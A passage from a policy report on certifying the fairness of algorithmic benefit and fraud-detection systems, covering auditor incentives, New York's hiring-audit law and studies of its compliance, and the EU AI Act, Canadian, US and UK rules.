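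Some changes, such as a gradual shift in who claims, have no obvious date, so the agency also has to monitor results continuously. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised public bodies that use risk profiling to investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, then check periodically whether it occurs anyway. How quickly monitoring can detect a problem depends on the number of claims. If a system like Smart Check wrongly flagged 14 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women, an assessor would need about 2,300 applications from each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is almost three times as many applications as the pilot handled. Collecting them would take roughly a year, close to the extra time de Koning wanted, and detecting a difference that affects a small group would take much longer.

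A certificate issued before launch should therefore be valid only for a limited trial, and the full certificate should depend on results from real use. The full certificate also needs an expiry date, because an agency may overlook a trigger or have a reason not to report it. The right period depends on how fast the benefit and its claimants change, but it must be long enough to collect the data for the next test.

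Without an expiry date, assurances about a system can stay published after the system is no longer used. Amsterdam stated in its public notice for Smart Check, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. The city last edited the notice in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project. The notice lists the model as "out of use" but still contains both claims.

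## Who certifies and how compliance fails

A certificate that covers a whole benefit process needs an assessor who can examine every part of the process and who stands to lose something by certifying a bad system.

### The possible assessors

| Assessor | Who pays | What it can examine | What it loses by a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | The agency | Claims, case files and staff, but often not a supplier's code | Little at first; later perhaps repayments and lawsuits, at public expense |
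| The supplier | The supplier | Code and training data, but often not how the agency uses the system | Future contracts, if anyone finds out |
| A paid auditor | The agency or supplier | Whatever the contract allows | Reputation, if anyone finds out |
| A university laboratory | Grants or the agency | Whatever the agency agrees to share | Academic reputation |
| An accredited body | Usually the applicant | Whatever the certification scheme requires | Its accreditation |
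| A regulator | Taxpayers | Whatever its legal powers cover | Public trust, but rarely money |

The agency, the supplier and the auditor usually lose more in the short term when a system fails certification than when an unfair one passes. After a fail, the agency has to shelve a system it has paid for, the supplier loses a sale, and the auditor may lose a client. A wrong pass harms them only if somebody discovers it, which took more than ten years in the Dutch student-finance case.

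Outsiders also give little weight to assessments by the agency or supplier. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) say this is partly because organisations rarely publish their internal audits.

A paid auditor depends on the client for access as well as income. In the Barcelona job agency audit, the funding terms limited Galdón-Clavell to examining bias and fairness. The audit listed privacy and governance as possible risks but did not measure them. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply with New York City's law on hiring tools. A firm that sells both audits and compliance software has a commercial reason to keep its clients satisfied, although the paper also points out the law's limitations.

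A university laboratory, the option India is exploring, usually avoids the conflict of interest that certifiers face when they could lose clients. A regulator has no clients, but it may lack the staff or skill to check audits properly, as happened in New York.

### Accreditation

ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines accreditation as a third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. An accreditation body for fairness assessors would examine their staff, methods and conflicts of interest, observe some of their work and reassess them periodically. An assessor that lost accreditation could no longer issue certificates under the scheme. A paid assessor that passed a bad system would therefore risk all its business under the scheme, not just one client.

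Under EU product law, member states designate outside assessors, called notified bodies, to examine a product's documentation and development procedures. The EU AI Act requires a notified body for only a few kinds of high-risk system and lets most providers assess their own systems.

Accreditation works only if there is a detailed standard to check the assessor against. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An accreditor could confirm that an auditor under such rules follows its own method consistently, but not that the method is good. The applicant also still pays the assessor under accreditation.

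### New York City's law on hiring software

The best evidence on compulsory bias audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144. It concerns hiring and promotion, not benefits, and most of the organisations it covers are private employers. The city passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* sets out three conditions for using such a tool:

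1. An independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The public can see information about the audit.
3. The employer has given candidates or employees the required notices.

The auditor calculates what share of each group the tool selects, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest to get an impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires this audit but sets no minimum ratio, so it does not require a tool to be certified as fair. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can keep using the tool if it publishes the figures, though other discrimination laws still apply.

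Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. A welfare law with the same definition would probably miss many risk scores, because agencies would argue, as Sweden's and Britain's did, that an official makes the final decision.

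### The "null compliance" study

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a jobseeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the employers were chosen because they hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

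| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The researchers could not conclude that the rest had broken the law. An employer with no visible report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have hidden the report somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so their figure of 5 per cent cannot be read as the share of covered employers that published an audit, though it is sometimes quoted that way, including in the Barcelona study.

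Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked why.

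Keeping a bad result private can make financial sense. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a single violation that continues for a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Publicity would affect a welfare agency differently because it doesn't compete for customers, but the agency might still want to keep evidence from claimants' lawyers.

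### What the published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for every audit published by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Eleven auditors conducted the audits, and three of them produced more than half the reports.

In this larger set, 53 per cent of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference from the earlier study comes from the counting method, since an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53 per cent if just one of them is low.

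Even the good results were uncertain, because in 83 per cent of audits some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not give their race, and all of them were Black and unsuccessful, the real selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio 0.6. Under that extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate might be below 0.8. If the applicants who left out their details had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28 per cent might be below 0.8.

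The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. Two audits could not show how the audited tool treats real people, because one took applicants' scores from a random number generator and the other used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

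One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and it reported no fails in its published audits. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied on complaints, but rejected candidates can hardly complain about a tool if the employer does not disclose its role. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement in the law's first two years "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's review.

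The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of them never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office or used its own enforcement workbook. It agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

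The law was still in force in August 2026, when the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) cited the comptroller's findings in a survey of AI employment rules. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, told the city to expect enforcement of existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and that it lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities.

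Auditors would benefit from stricter enforcement too. Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting, one of the three busiest auditors under the law.

### Hiring tools that pass on average

Even an audit done honestly can miss discrimination if it combines too many decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examined software from the supplier pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each job recommends or rejects them. The data cover 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

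Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That passes the four-fifths rule, and the company's own researchers had reported a similar result. But under US guidelines, the rule applies to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues applied it that way, 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 per cent on Asian applicants. These positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people.

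Averaging across jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. One model recommends 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the first job, and another recommends 30 and 50 for the second. Each group gets 90 recommendations, so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 1 overall, but it is 0.6 for the second job. An agency that combined several benefits or local offices in one fairness test could hide a disparity in the same way. The example calculation in New York's official guidance appears to merge positions and even employers.

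The researchers used a stricter test of significance because they were testing so many positions. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 10.6 to 17.6 per cent. The true extent could be larger still, because about 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race.

The study does not establish that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Game-based tests may also differ from software that reads CVs.

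The supplier had tried to remove bias from each model. In an earlier study funded by the supplier, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the supplier had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That study checked a step in development, while Bommasani and colleagues checked the results in use, so the supplier's funding does not necessarily explain why the findings differ.

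Relying on one supplier created another problem. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten, more than chance would explain. If many local authorities bought their fraud scores from one company, a claimant whom the software wrongly flagged in one town could well be flagged again after moving to another.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

Many public bodies cannot test software before buying it, so they ask the supplier about it. In the United States, more than 300 public organisations use the AI FactSheet, a form from the GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions for suppliers on topics such as data, testing and intended use.

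In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues reviewed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Officials wanted the forms to help them assess risks. Suppliers often treated them as marketing or as a formality, and many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

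Suppliers had understandable reasons for saying little. The forms are often public, so a frank answer about error rates could help competitors or create legal trouble, while a vague one carries no penalty. The suppliers interviewed sold products such as survey analysis and process automation, so the findings may not apply exactly to benefit systems. Suppliers would presumably have a stronger incentive to be vague about a system that can stop someone's income.

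Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, to be followed by demonstrations, tests or an outside evaluation. For example, an agency could ask for the false positive rate for each group, then check it on its own claims before signing the contract.

### A government that certifies itself

Under New York's hiring law, the employer, the software company, the enforcing department and the courts are separate, whereas in welfare one government may buy the system, run it, appoint the regulator and defend the system in court.

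The usual penalties are weaker against public agencies. The Dutch tax administration's fine for the childcare benefits scandal only moved money from one part of the state to another. An agency can also disregard official criticism, as a Swedish agency did for seven years after an inspectorate found unequal treatment. Governments may gain from errors because every wrongful refusal saves money, and the judge in the South African grant case saw this as a motive.

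New York City requires outside audits of hiring tools but is less strict about the software its own agencies use. The state comptroller found in 2023 that city agencies, including the one responsible for child welfare, governed AI in an "ad hoc" way. A follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the comptroller's recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used, so it had no complete list.

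A new city law requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate these tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts. The office will also be part of the government whose software it evaluates. The comptroller, by contrast, is a state official and does not answer to the mayor. A national audit office that reports to parliament could be similarly independent of a welfare ministry.

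### Possible remedies

A regulator could choose auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, so that no auditor depends for its income on the body it audits. The best evidence for this approach comes from pollution control, where researchers have found false data from third-party auditors, as Wright and colleagues note. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid them centrally and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show what random assignment would do alone. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than the fairness of a benefit system.

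Assigning auditors at random requires enough competent auditors to choose from, and eleven auditors produced all the New York reports. In welfare, someone outside the ministry would also have to draw the auditor, because otherwise the ministry would still control the choice.

Public reports would let outsiders check the auditor's work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a central public archive and keep old versions available. For benefits systems, the auditor could send the report straight to the archive so that the agency could not withhold a bad result. But an agency that can declare its own system exempt would have no audit to submit, so the law would need to name the systems it covers or let an outside body decide which systems are covered.

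If auditors were liable, they could have to pay damages for wrongly passing a system. The nearest current case concerns a supplier, the software company Workday. A US federal judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under anti-discrimination law because it screens applicants for its clients, Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Sarah Bana, one of the Stanford study's lead researchers, told Dunham that the legal risk still lies with the employer. If auditors faced similar claims, they might charge more or certify fewer systems. It seems reasonable to hold them liable for negligence, such as accepting random numbers as test data, but holding them liable for every system that later shows a disparity would punish them for chance and for changes the agency made after the audit.

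Giving researchers access costs the auditor nothing and can expose problems that an audit was not designed to find. The agreement behind the Stanford study barred the supplier from editing or vetoing the research. Few suppliers are likely to accept such terms voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage others. They suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory, as the EU already does for very large online platforms. Benefit records are more sensitive, but Amsterdam found a workable compromise by running the journalists' tests itself and returning only totals.

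Few audit prices are public. Deloitte charged €35,000 for its work on Smart Check, about 7 per cent of what Amsterdam spent on the system. The fee excludes the time staff spent rechecking flagged applications. If a certificate depends on outcomes in real use, those checks could easily cost more than the auditor.

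## What the law already requires

The EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk benefit system to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including some on bias, before it goes into use. But the provider normally assesses this itself, and the Act sets no limit on how far results may differ between groups. Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom have their own rules for public bodies, but none requires a fairness certificate from an outside assessor. India's fairness standard is voluntary, and New York City's audit law covers only hiring and promotion.

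### Which benefit systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. *Recital 58* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains that claimants typically depend on these benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

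The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) applies the point to specific uses.

| Use of AI | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommending whether someone should get unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flagging benefit claims for a fraud check | High-risk, even if an official decides whether there was fraud |
| Ranking applicants for social housing or home care | High-risk |
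| Suggesting support services that fit a person's needs and pre-filling the forms | Outside point 5(a), if the system does not evaluate eligibility |
| Checking companies' claims for reimbursement | Outside point 5(a) |
| Translating applications, or summarising medical reports that an official must also check | Within point 5(a), but exempt |

The second row matters most for fraud units. Having an official make the final decision, which is the Swedish and British agencies' defence, would not change the classification, because the European Commission recognises that a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The rules are looser for banks, because the Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud from its rule on credit scoring, while point 5(a) has no such exception for benefits.

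The exemption in the last row comes from Article 6(3), which covers systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. It does not apply to systems that profile individuals, so a personal risk score cannot qualify. A summarising tool can qualify, on the assumption that the official also reads the relevant parts of the report. If a busy caseworker reads only the summary, and it leaves out a disability, the tool could influence the decision without having to meet the high-risk requirements.

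The draft also excludes tax remission, so Amsterdam's software that identifies which requests for local tax relief qualify would probably fall outside point 5(a), although the relief may matter as much to a poor household as a small benefit does.

### Software that follows fixed rules

Under the companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), software must first be an AI system to be classified as high-risk. The Act defines AI as software that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

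The Catalan software that checks households' energy protection and a Robodebt-style calculation that averages income would probably both fall outside this definition. The boundary is less clear for expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded. The amended Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lists them among the technologies that outside assessors may be qualified to examine. A supplier of complex eligibility software could therefore argue that its product is not AI, and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

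Equality, data protection and administrative law still apply to fixed-rule software. But the AI Act does not require anyone to assess it before launch, even though Robodebt, which used fixed rules, did more damage than many machine-learning models.

### Duties on data and bias

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the agency will use the system. If developers did not train the system on data, these duties apply only to the test data.

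The provider's technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. Where appropriate, the instructions for the deployer must state how well the system performs for particular groups.

The Act does not specify which fairness measure to use, so a provider can choose whichever one makes its system look fair. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu Ljungholm, 2026) calls the duty "formally present and substantively empty" because the Act specifies no measure. That goes a little too far, because a provider that found serious bias and did nothing about it would break the law whichever measure had revealed it.

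The agency that uses the system has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and, where it controls the input data, ensure the data are relevant and representative. Article 4a allows the agency to use sensitive data to look for bias but does not require it to look. The provider must keep collecting information on performance after launch, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this.

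### How the provider assesses itself

Under Article 43, the provider of a benefit system follows a procedure called internal control:

1. Check that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, complies with the Act.
2. Examine the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements, including those on data.
3. Check that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system match the documentation.
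4. Sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark.

No outside body takes part. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer, so it signs the declaration for its own system. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party declaration, not certification.

The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A change in who claims the benefit does not count either, although it can also create a disparity.

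The Act could become stricter without a new law. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other uses in Annex III, including benefits, unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. The Commission would probably also have to amend the list of fields in which assessors can be approved, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses on it. The 2026 amendments let the Commission do this too.

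The Act also has rules for trials before launch, but they fit fraud detection poorly. A provider can test a high-risk system in real conditions for six months, and for another six if it notifies the regulator and explains why. That would have been about long enough for Amsterdam's pilot, but participants must normally give informed consent. Claimants who expect trouble from a fraud check may well refuse, and the error rates among those who agree could then differ from those among all claimants.

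### The impact assessment and the public register

Article 27 requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk benefit system. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they may suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval.

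The European Commission has asked for comments on a standard questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The 2026 amendments let agencies refer to relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. This saves work, but a data protection assessment may contain nothing about error rates for different groups.

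The provider also has to register the system in an EU database, and the public body has to register its use of the system. A public body may not use a high-risk system that the provider has not registered. The public can read the instructions for use and a summary of the impact assessment. The instructions may include figures for particular groups, but the full test reports stay in the provider's files.

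A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must also register the system. The original Act required a short summary of why the provider considered the system exempt, but the 2026 amendments removed this summary from the register. The public can still see which exemption the provider relies on.

National equality bodies can get more information by requesting documents from the market surveillance authority under the amended Article 77. The authority must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could use this power to check a provider's choice of fairness measure, if it has staff who can interpret the results.

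Companies that break their main duties under the Act face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller firms. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a welfare agency in some countries may face no fine. The €15 million or 3 per cent maximum does not apply to the duty to carry out an impact assessment, so the penalty for skipping one depends on national law.

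### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules for benefit systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it, but that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. An agency that launched a risk-scoring system in November 2027 and did not substantially modify it could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rules applied.

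The European Union gave the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

### The unfinished standard on bias

European standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, before listing a finished standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law.

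The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, was not published in the Official Journal until October 2026. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers the organisation, not the fairness of a particular model.

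The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes it as a response to the Commission's request for a standard on data governance. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026 on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm.

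DIN's summary also describes the scope as including "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If a standard used only that definition, an agency could keep unequal treatment from counting as bias by specifying only that its model should find as many incorrect claims as possible. The word "including" allows a broader definition, and discrimination law applies whatever the agency specifies.

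The planned standards also cover more than bias. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists separate drafts on risk management and human oversight. An assessor who followed only the bias standard could miss the kind of disparity that staff added at the Dutch student-finance agency.

A finished standard would not settle who should decide what counts as fair. *Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards bodies, reports the concern that CEN and CENELEC lack the legitimacy to settle moral questions that legislators left open. Groups with opposing interests may also be unable to agree while experts still disagree about methods. The objection about legitimacy is strong when a committee of engineers sets the permitted gap between groups in wrongful benefit refusals, but weaker when the committee specifies how to calculate the gap and leaves the limit to parliament.

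On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's official complaints investigator, called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Canada's scored assessment and peer review

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess their systems. It covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules, so it avoids the main gap in the AI Act. It does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

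Before launch, the department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers on risk produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, that puts the system in one of four levels. Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards, the tool reduces the risk score by 15 per cent. A score of 55 then falls to about 47, which moves the system from Level III to Level II. This removes the requirement, which applies at Levels III and IV, that a person make the final decision.

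The department must also test its data and model for unintended bias before launch. From Level II upwards, it must have the system peer reviewed and publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The reviewer can be an academic, a specialist from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or an expert from another part of government. At Level IV the department needs at least two reviewers, although at any level it can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

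A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring outside permission, but the Board is part of the same government and the directive sets no fairness threshold for approval. A department that breaks the rules faces internal management measures, not fines.

The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, a much shorter transition than the EU allows.

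### Federal and state rules in the United States

Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, such as those on federal benefits. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions close to real use and write an impact assessment. The assessment must consider civil rights and include a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. An official must then accept the remaining risk.

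Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using systems that did not comply. Their chief AI officers can grant waivers. Agencies publish lists of their AI uses but do not have to publish the impact assessments.

The memorandum replaced a stricter one from March 2024, which required agencies to assess whether a system affecting people's rights produced unfair disparities and to stop using it if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The current memorandum does not separately require agencies to measure disparities. A December 2025 memorandum sets principles for "unbiased AI", but these concern the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models that agencies buy, not error rates for different groups of claimants.

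Much of the American welfare system falls outside these memoranda because states administer food assistance and Medicaid. State law varies widely. Since February 2024, Connecticut has barred state agencies from introducing an AI system without first assessing whether it will cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. If the agency's head concludes that it will, the agency may not use the system. Fairness is therefore a condition of use, although the agency assesses its own system and the law sets no numerical limit.

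Texas took almost the opposite approach in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A fairness test that found a large gap between groups would therefore not be enough to show a breach.

### Britain's equality duty

The United Kingdom has no general requirement to certify or test benefit systems. The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty applies to fixed rules, learned models and decisions by officials, but it concerns how a body reaches a decision and does not guarantee a fair result.

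The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software in 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police over facial recognition. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges held that the police had broken the duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though they did not find that it was. A welfare agency could draw the lesson that it cannot leave the question of bias entirely to its supplier.

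The judgment did not prescribe a fairness measure, an independent assessor or a pass mark. Public bodies in England do not have to publish every equality analysis, but government policy requires central departments to publish records describing many of the algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public.

A claimant or campaign group can ask a court to declare a decision unlawful, usually after the system is in use. Popescu Ljungholm uses a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications to show what can happen when discrimination law is in force but nobody has to check that a system complies before launch. The tool used nationality to assign risk ratings, and the Home Office dropped it in August 2020 after a legal challenge.

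Other protections have since loosened. Changes to data protection law that took effect in February 2026 allow fully automated decisions in more situations, though people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

### What the Dutch SyRI judgment added

SyRI was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing fraud with benefits, taxes or labour rules. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, explain how it worked:

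1. The participating public bodies and the welfare ministry chose a risk model, and the bodies supplied their data.
2. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the combined records with the model's risk indicators.
3. It restored the identities of people whose records looked suspicious and sent their files to the ministry.
4. The ministry examined the files and sent risk reports to the participating bodies.

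The law allowed the use of 17 broad categories of data. One indicator was a sharp rise in a person's bank balance within a year, which could suggest hidden assets. The government kept the risk models, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret, even from the court, because it feared that fraudsters would exploit them.

Civil rights groups, a trade union and a council representing benefit recipients were among those who sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation was unlawful. It accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud and to use new technology to do so. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between this interest and the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

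The main problem was secrecy. The court could not verify what the system did or whether the intrusion was necessary, and the state had no duty to tell people that it had filed a risk report on them. The legislation also let the state use almost any kind of personal data, and the state had not carried out a data protection impact assessment for each project.

Discrimination was a secondary factor. The court saw a risk that SyRI would inadvertently link people to fraud because of low social status or an immigration background, and it noted that the state had used the system only in poor neighbourhoods. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and it did not compare error rates between groups. The South African judge who struck down automated checks on grants did not find discrimination or compare error rates either. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider it innovative that the Dutch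 court treated protection from discrimination as part of the right to private life.

They also caution that the ruling came from a lower court and depended on the facts of the case. It did not ban risk scoring in general and had limited practical effect. The Dutch student-finance agency kept scoring students until 2023, and Amsterdam continued to develop Smart Check.

The judgment suggests that a confidential fairness certificate would not have changed the outcome for SyRI. A certificate could have reassured the court about discrimination, but people would still have had no way to learn that the state had assessed them or to check why. An agency in a similar position would need to disclose enough about its model for a court to review it.

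The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened individual rights under data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. Popescu Ljungholm describes two rulings on credit scores. In 2023 the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if somebody else relies on it decisively. That weakens the argument that a score is harmless because an official signs the decision. In 2025 it ruled that trade secrets cannot justify a blanket refusal to explain how a decision was made. Both rulings help people who already know that an algorithm has assessed them and can afford to go to court, but neither requires anyone to compare a system's results across groups before launch.

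### How the rules compare

Where these rules require some form of approval before use, it comes from the provider, the agency or another part of the same government.

| Rule | Test required | By whom | Published? | Pass needed before use? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Examination for bias, with no set measure, and an impact assessment | Provider tests; public body assesses impact | Register entry and summary, but not full test reports | Yes, but the provider declares it | Fines for companies; national law decides for public bodies |
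| Canada's directive | Bias test, scored impact assessment and, from Level II, peer review | Department, with reviewers from inside or outside government | Impact assessment, and at least a summary of the review | Treasury Board approval at Level IV, with no fairness threshold | Internal measures |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Test before launch and impact assessment, with no set fairness measure | Agency, including an internal reviewer | List of AI uses, but not the assessments | An agency official must accept the risk | Agency must stop using the system |
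| Connecticut's law | Assessment of unlawful discrimination and disparate impact | Agency | List of AI systems | Yes, in the agency's own judgement | No specific fine |
| UK equality duty | Reasonable enquiries about possible bias, with no set method | Public body | Not every analysis in England | No | A court can rule the decision unlawful |

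## Should certification be compulsory?

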